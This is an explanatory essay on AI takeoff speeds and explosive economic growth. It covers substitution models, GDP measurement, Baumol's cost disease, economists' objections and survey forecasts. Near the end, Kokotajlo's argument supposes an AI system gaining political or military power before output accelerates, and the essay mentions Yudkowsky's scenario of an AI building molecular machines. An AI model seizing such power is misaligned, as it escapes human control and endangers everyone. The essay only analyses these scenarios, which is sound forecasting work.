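The timing is much less believable than the sequence. Potlogea and Ho consider the default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns that the simulation's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. The simulation assumes that AI can replace workers without needing robots, which makes growth too fast. But if the world did invest heavily in advance, full automation would begin with a large stock of chips, so a chip shortage would be less likely to hold back Binder's first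 doublings.

### When does a four-year doubling come first?

Output can rise gradually and still miss Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which requires a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years but remain too small a part of the economy to affect GDP much until it was about to take over. A commenter replied with a simple model in which AI and people are perfect substitutes:

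total output = human output + AI output

Let human output stay at 1 and AI output be a at the start of some year. If AI output multiplies by m each year, the total doubles in that year when:

1 + m × a = 2 × (1 + a), or a = 1 / (m − 2)

When the first one-year doubling begins, total output is therefore 1 + 1 / (m − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was tiny and the total was close to 1. Output has doubled over those four years only if 1 / (m − 2) is at least about 1, so m must be about 3 or less.

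| Growth in total output | m = 2.5 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before the one-year doubling | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Three years before | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Two years before | 36% | 20% | 9% |
| The year before | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Year of the doubling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total increase over the four years before | 185% | 98% | 50% |

At m = 3, output falls just short of doubling in four years, but it more than doubles if human output also grows by 3 percent a year. At m = 4, the takeoff is fast even with that human growth. In all three cases, AI output grows so quickly that there are few years with growth of 50 percent or more.

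The commenter appears to be Christiano, since the comment mentions an earlier estimate of 30 percent for a fast takeoff, which matches his. The commenter raises that estimate to 40 to 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the boundary, and puts the probability of a far more abrupt change below 10 percent.

The commenter also gives reasons why takeoff could be slower than the model implies. If AI and people do better together than apart, AI raises output earlier, while people still do much of the work. The commenter thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone makes takeoff clearly slow, because people would manage long projects while AI did the shorter tasks. Building computers also takes time, and investment can't keep growing as fast as it has. But most AI systems might work on AI research, which employs few people, and so speed up AI progress long before they matter to the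 wider economy. Another commenter doubts that people and AI would complement each other much, because the human part of a job would slow the whole job down.

### Would the world see the fast growth coming?

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In related discussions, Kokotajlo put it at about 70 percent. Yudkowsky thinks the economy is very unlikely to double over four years before a fast takeoff.

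Besides regulation and slow adoption, Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect no fast growth beforehand. In a passage that *The fast takeoff motte bailey* quotes, he argues that GDP tends to return to its trend, but an AI that built molecular machines could leave the trend without being pushed back. The comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* proposes a test based on AI's yearly revenue before it transforms the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the question open.

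Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano depends largely on dates. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, weaker AI has little time to spread through the economy. If the first one-year doubling began in 2030, and the world economy grew 3.1 percent in 2026, growth would have to average about 25 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 for a four-year doubling to finish first.

Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Kokotajlo some support. Davidson thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to all of it in less than three years, and a 25 percent chance that this will take less than one year. Companies would need more time to put such systems to use, so much of the effect on GDP could come after AI was already able to do all of this work.

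If human researchers still limit new technology, Christiano's sequence is more likely, because Yudkowsky's abrupt ending depends on AI inventing technology that people don't have. Ignoring construction delays and costlier mining, automated factories using 2017 methods would multiply their output by at most about 2.2 each year. At that rate, AI output would have to be five times human output before total output could double in a year, and a four-year doubling would come first by a wide margin. With the delays and mining costs included, the factories' output grows by at most 80 percent a year, so the economy never doubles in one year.

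AI that works only on computers could expand faster. The stock of Nvidia AI chips has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. If better software also doubled the work each chip could do every year, m would be 4.6. If slower research cut that software gain to 25 percent a year, m would be about 2.9, just low enough for a four-year doubling to come first. But human researchers, with growing teams and computing budgets, made much of the recent progress in software, so limiting research to humans would not bring m below 3 right away.

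The gradual sequence also requires research to stay human-limited long enough. With half-year construction delays and a 50 percent saving rate, the economy in Binder's model takes more than four years after full automation to double. If people let AI take over research after only two years, the economy would still be partway through its first doubling, and a one-year doubling could come before a four-year one.

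## What could keep measured GDP growth below the physical maximum?

Even if an economy doubled its factories, power plants and robots in a year, its measured GDP would probably grow by less than 100 percent. Statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it, and the products whose output machines increase fastest would become cheap, so their growth would add less to GDP. Growth could also stay below the physical maximum if people chose to consume their gains instead of reinvesting them, or if governments stopped firms from building.

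### How GDP counts cheap goods

Nobody can add tonnes of steel to hours of nursing. Statisticians instead average the growth rates of different products, using each product's share of spending as its weight:

real GDP growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

When a product becomes plentiful, its price falls. If the elasticity of substitution between products is below 1, people buy only a little more of it, so they spend less on it in total and its weight in GDP shrinks.

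Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on personal care. The quantity of goods doubles every year, the quantity of care grows by 2 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. GDP grows by 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 2, or 51 percent, in the first year. The ratio of goods to care is then 1.96 times what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, people will buy that many goods only if their price relative to care falls by 74 percent. They then spend 51 cents on goods for every dollar they spend on care, so the weight of goods in GDP growth drops from 50 to 34 percent.

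| Year | Share of spending on goods at the start | GDP growth with start-of-year weights | Averaging start- and end-of-year prices | Using first-year prices throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 34% | 35% | 24% | 67% |
| 3 | 21% | 22% | 15% | 80% |
| 4 | 12% | 13% | 9% | 89% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% | 6% | 94% |

After five years, goods are 32 times as plentiful, but GDP has little more than doubled under the averaging method that American statisticians use. The last column shows what GDP would be if statisticians never updated the prices they use to calculate it. The United States stopped using fixed prices for this in 1996, partly because computer prices were falling so quickly that using old prices exaggerated growth.

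If the elasticity were 2, people would spend a rising share of their money on goods, and growth measured with start-of-year weights would be 51, 59 and 67 percent in the first three years.

In an economy without foreign trade, the share of spending that goes on new machines and buildings equals the share of income that people save, so if people keep saving half their income, investment goods keep half the weight in GDP, however cheap they become. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where machines build more machines but consumer goods still need human labour, 50 percent annual growth in machines raised consumption by about 14 percent a year. If spending were split equally between machines and consumer goods, GDP would grow by about 32 percent a year.

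### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the same shift in spending in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did in 1800, but musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, causes services whose productivity grows slowly to take up a growing share of spending.

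A central objection in Benjamin Jones's *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, is that rapid productivity growth in one sector can shrink that sector's share of GDP, which limits its effect on overall growth. In 2018, an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But food has become so cheap that farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computers have improved even faster than farm machinery, yet productivity growth in the United States has, if anything, slowed.

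In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth can stay steady and capital's share of income can stay well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything, because automated products keep getting cheaper. In Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks that improve most slowly, or "weak links," limit output in a similar way.

Some services might stay scarce even if machines could perform them. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already make coffee, yet cafés in Washington, DC pay baristas about $17 an hour before tips because customers like a person to serve them. Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who reviewed Davidson's report, expects people to choose handmade goods as everything else becomes cheap.

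More machines may also fail to produce more of what people want. AI could drive every car, but as Benjamin Jones notes, adding cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and could make traffic worse. Faster travel would require a different kind of vehicle, which would take longer to develop because human researchers still limit new technology.

### How much would a few human services matter?

If machines could do any job, the only work left for people would be services that customers insisted on getting from a human. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much those services could limit output. They show that if the elasticity of substitution between products is constant, GDP rises in proportion to consumers' utility, a measure of how well off they are. The largest possible rise is given by the earlier formula for research capacity, with human services in place of human research tasks.

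If people insisted on human workers for a quarter of what they buy, and the elasticity of substitution between those services and everything else were one-third, output could rise up to eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think a share of 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of about 0.7 are more realistic. With a 10 percent share and that elasticity, output could rise roughly 3,000-fold. These ceilings assume that all displaced workers move into the services that require humans. If none did, the eightfold rise would be twofold.

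Even if the ceiling is high, growth can slow well before the economy reaches it. Suppose human services start at 10 percent of consumer spending and don't grow at all, while all other consumption grows by 50 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.7, measured consumption growth falls from 45 percent at first to about 40 percent after five years and 31 percent after ten. If the elasticity is 0.5, growth falls to 27 percent after five years and 7 percent after ten. Growth would slow more gradually if displaced workers expanded human services, or if investment remained a large share of GDP.

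The same sensitivity explains a disagreement between Benjamin Jones and Davidson. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that it would quadruple, using an elasticity of two-thirds. Both results are possible if workers stay in their old tasks, but Jones's requires an elasticity of about 0.37. If workers could move to the remaining tasks, output would at least double even with an elasticity of zero, and it would increase eightfold under Davidson's assumptions.

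### Who would buy twice as much?

Vollrath's other objection is that people may not want so much more output. If productivity grew by 30 percent a year and a third of that growth reached wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and could afford to retire or work 15 hours a week. Davidson answered that fewer human hours wouldn't reduce output if robots did the work. Vollrath accepted this as a long-run possibility but thought owners might then build fewer robots, since a family can use only so many robot servants.

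There is plenty of unmet demand in poorer countries. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so bringing everyone up to the American level would multiply output sixfold. That would take less than four and a half years at 50 percent growth. Davidson also notes that some people already spend more than $1 million a year. An average income that high would be about a hundred times today's, and reaching it would take about 11 years at the same rate. Vollrath agreed that poor countries weaken his argument, but added that growth this fast would soon make them rich too.

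Benjamin Jones doubts that AI would bring poor countries up to that level, because many have failed to adopt technology that already exists. Economists usually blame corruption, insecure property rights and conflict, and it isn't clear how AI would fix these problems. Davidson replied that skilled foreigners who move to poor countries often earn nearly as much as they did at home, which suggests that a shortage of skills is part of the problem. Even so, people who own no machines and have lost their wages can't buy much unless governments or owners share the proceeds.

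### Who would keep investing?

Output can also double without consumption doubling, if people use the extra output to build more machines. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that if capital owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty housing developments. Machines that nobody will ever use are a bad investment, but the foundation also accepts that shortfalls in total demand are temporary and that governments can correct them. In an economy where capital earns 50 percent a year, people have a strong reason to save, because anyone who puts off spending $100 for five years will have about $760 to spend.

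Binder argues that rivalry could keep investment high even if owners had everything they wanted. If weapons became much cheaper to produce, Baumol's reasoning implies that governments would spend a smaller share of income on them. Davidson suggests that governments competing for power might spend a larger share instead, and Vollrath agrees. Weapons count towards GDP at the price the government pays, so an arms race would raise measured growth even if nobody's life improved.

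Vollrath also thought people might never tire of better health, which would give them a reason to keep building machines for medical research. If human researchers still limit new technology, more machines could build hospitals and make existing medicines, but they could do much less to find new ones.

### Regulation, permits and land

Governments could restrict the training of AI systems, limit the data companies may use, or require human supervision in places like hospitals and courts. A supervision rule has the same economic effect as a preference for human service, because both reserve some work for people no matter how many machines are available.

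Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Skilled workers left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. This is weak evidence about domestic restrictions, because Britain was trying to stop other countries from copying its machines, not to stop its own firms from using them. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect military competition to make AI regulation more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

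Benjamin Jones expects resistance from people with something to lose, such as doctors, lawyers, pilots, public-sector unions and the owners of old equipment. Davidson answers that one permissive region would be enough, because other regions would copy it or its economy would eventually outgrow theirs.

If only one region grew quickly, world growth could stay low for years. Suppose a region with 1 percent of world output grew by 50 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent. World growth would be only 6 percent after five years and 17 percent after ten, and the region would overtake the rest of the world combined after about 12 years. The region would also need enough land, power and metals, and other countries could refuse to sell it chips.

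Permit delays could also slow growth. In Binder's model of the transition, an extra six months of construction delay postpones the first doubling by about a year and a half. A permit delay of the same length would do less damage if firms could apply well in advance, because materials would not sit idle in unfinished buildings.

The world has enough land for several doublings of the economy, but governments may not allow building on much of it. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could physically expand more than sixtyfold, but much of the rest is farmland or forest. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the risk from scarce inputs in general. After farming began, growth sped up about thirtyfold before slow population growth became a bottleneck. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40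 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower this estimate because they find no specific input that seems likely to run short so soon.

They rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent growth of more than 30 percent a year:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents such growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | 10–33% |
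| Automation proceeds too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| People prefer human services | 1–10% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the first five objections each had a 20 percent chance of blocking growth and the other four each had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, there would be about a 27 percent chance that none of them blocked it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance closer to 50 percent because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI turned out to be less valuable than expected, governments would find it easier to restrict and companies would automate more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu's ratings don't assume that human researchers still limit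 new technology. If they did, the chance of 30 percent growth would be lower.

### What do experts expect?

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares two economists' widely different estimates of AI's economic effect. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, while some of Anton Korinek's scenarios reach 18 percent annual GDP growth.

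Most of that gap concerns automation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes Acemoglu's 2024 estimate as covering realistic near-term uses of AI. He thinks most tasks that AI can now affect have low value or are too hard to automate reliably. Korinek models an economy in which AI can do most work better than people, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Both could be right, since they describe different levels of AI ability.

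Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast US growth first without assuming a particular scenario, then assuming a "rapid" one. In the rapid scenario, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts for average annual GDP growth from 2045 to 2049.

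| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even in that scenario, their typical 80 percent range for growth was 1 to 7 percent, far below 30 percent. One superforecaster, however, predicted growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050.

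Limits on human researchers can't explain the low forecasts, because AI does research in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. They noted that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. Ageing populations, trade wars and political instability could offset some of the gains, and chips, power plants and data centres take time to build. Several economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, which none has done before. The American wartime economy grew that fast, but only for three years.

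The scenario's definition of AI capability may also have lowered the forecasts. AI counts as capable of a task if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Machines that cost as much as the workers they replace would add labour without making it cheaper, whereas the calculations that give annual doubling rely on much cheaper machines. Participants also had to allow for regulation and slow adoption, which the scenario did not specify.

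Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The survey is good evidence of what these experts believe, but no one, including the economists, has experience of an economy with unlimited machine workers.

People also disagree about the economics in Davidson's report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gives explosive growth this century about a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They consider any figure below 20 percent unreasonably low. Benjamin Jones calls 30 percent annual growth very unlikely, though he finds a decade of it more plausible than a century. He doubts both that AI will automate everything and that complete automation would remove the bottlenecks. Even if AI could replace people in every task, Vollrath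 puts the chance of explosive growth in output close to zero, but he gives explosive growth in productivity about 20 percent. His estimates differ because he thinks people would respond to abundance by working less, building less and buying things that are slow to make.

### Is GDP the right yardstick?

Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor way to judge AI takeoff because the most important events could happen before it accelerates. He is most concerned about the point when people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe. An AI system might gain political or military power in less time than it takes to build factories, or it might be too expensive for ordinary jobs but still useful to a government. He compares this to European colonialism, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, when world output had barely begun to accelerate.

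A commenter replied that Europe's growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700, while the world's grew by about 0.09 and 0.18 percent. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. His broader point still holds, because a country can gain power over others long before total output doubles. He would judge a takeoff by whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones, how many groups have advanced AI, and how strange and fast-moving the world has become.

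GDP is more useful for measuring economic growth. It covers every industry, statisticians calculate it by published rules, and it gives little weight to output that nobody will pay for. Its known errors are small compared with a change in growth from 3 to 50 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points to annual US growth between 1995 and 2014. They also find that later revisions to GDP in rich countries are usually unbiased. New products and bursts of growth could cause larger errors, but statistical agencies would have strong reasons to adapt.

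Physical measures are a better test than GDP of what machines can do. If a preference for human services held GDP back, electricity use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively. Davidson also wants to separate what people consume from what AI systems and robots use, because he thinks AI and robot use could keep growing quickly for longer. An economy could double its electricity, steel and robots in a year while its GDP grew by 30 or 40 percent.
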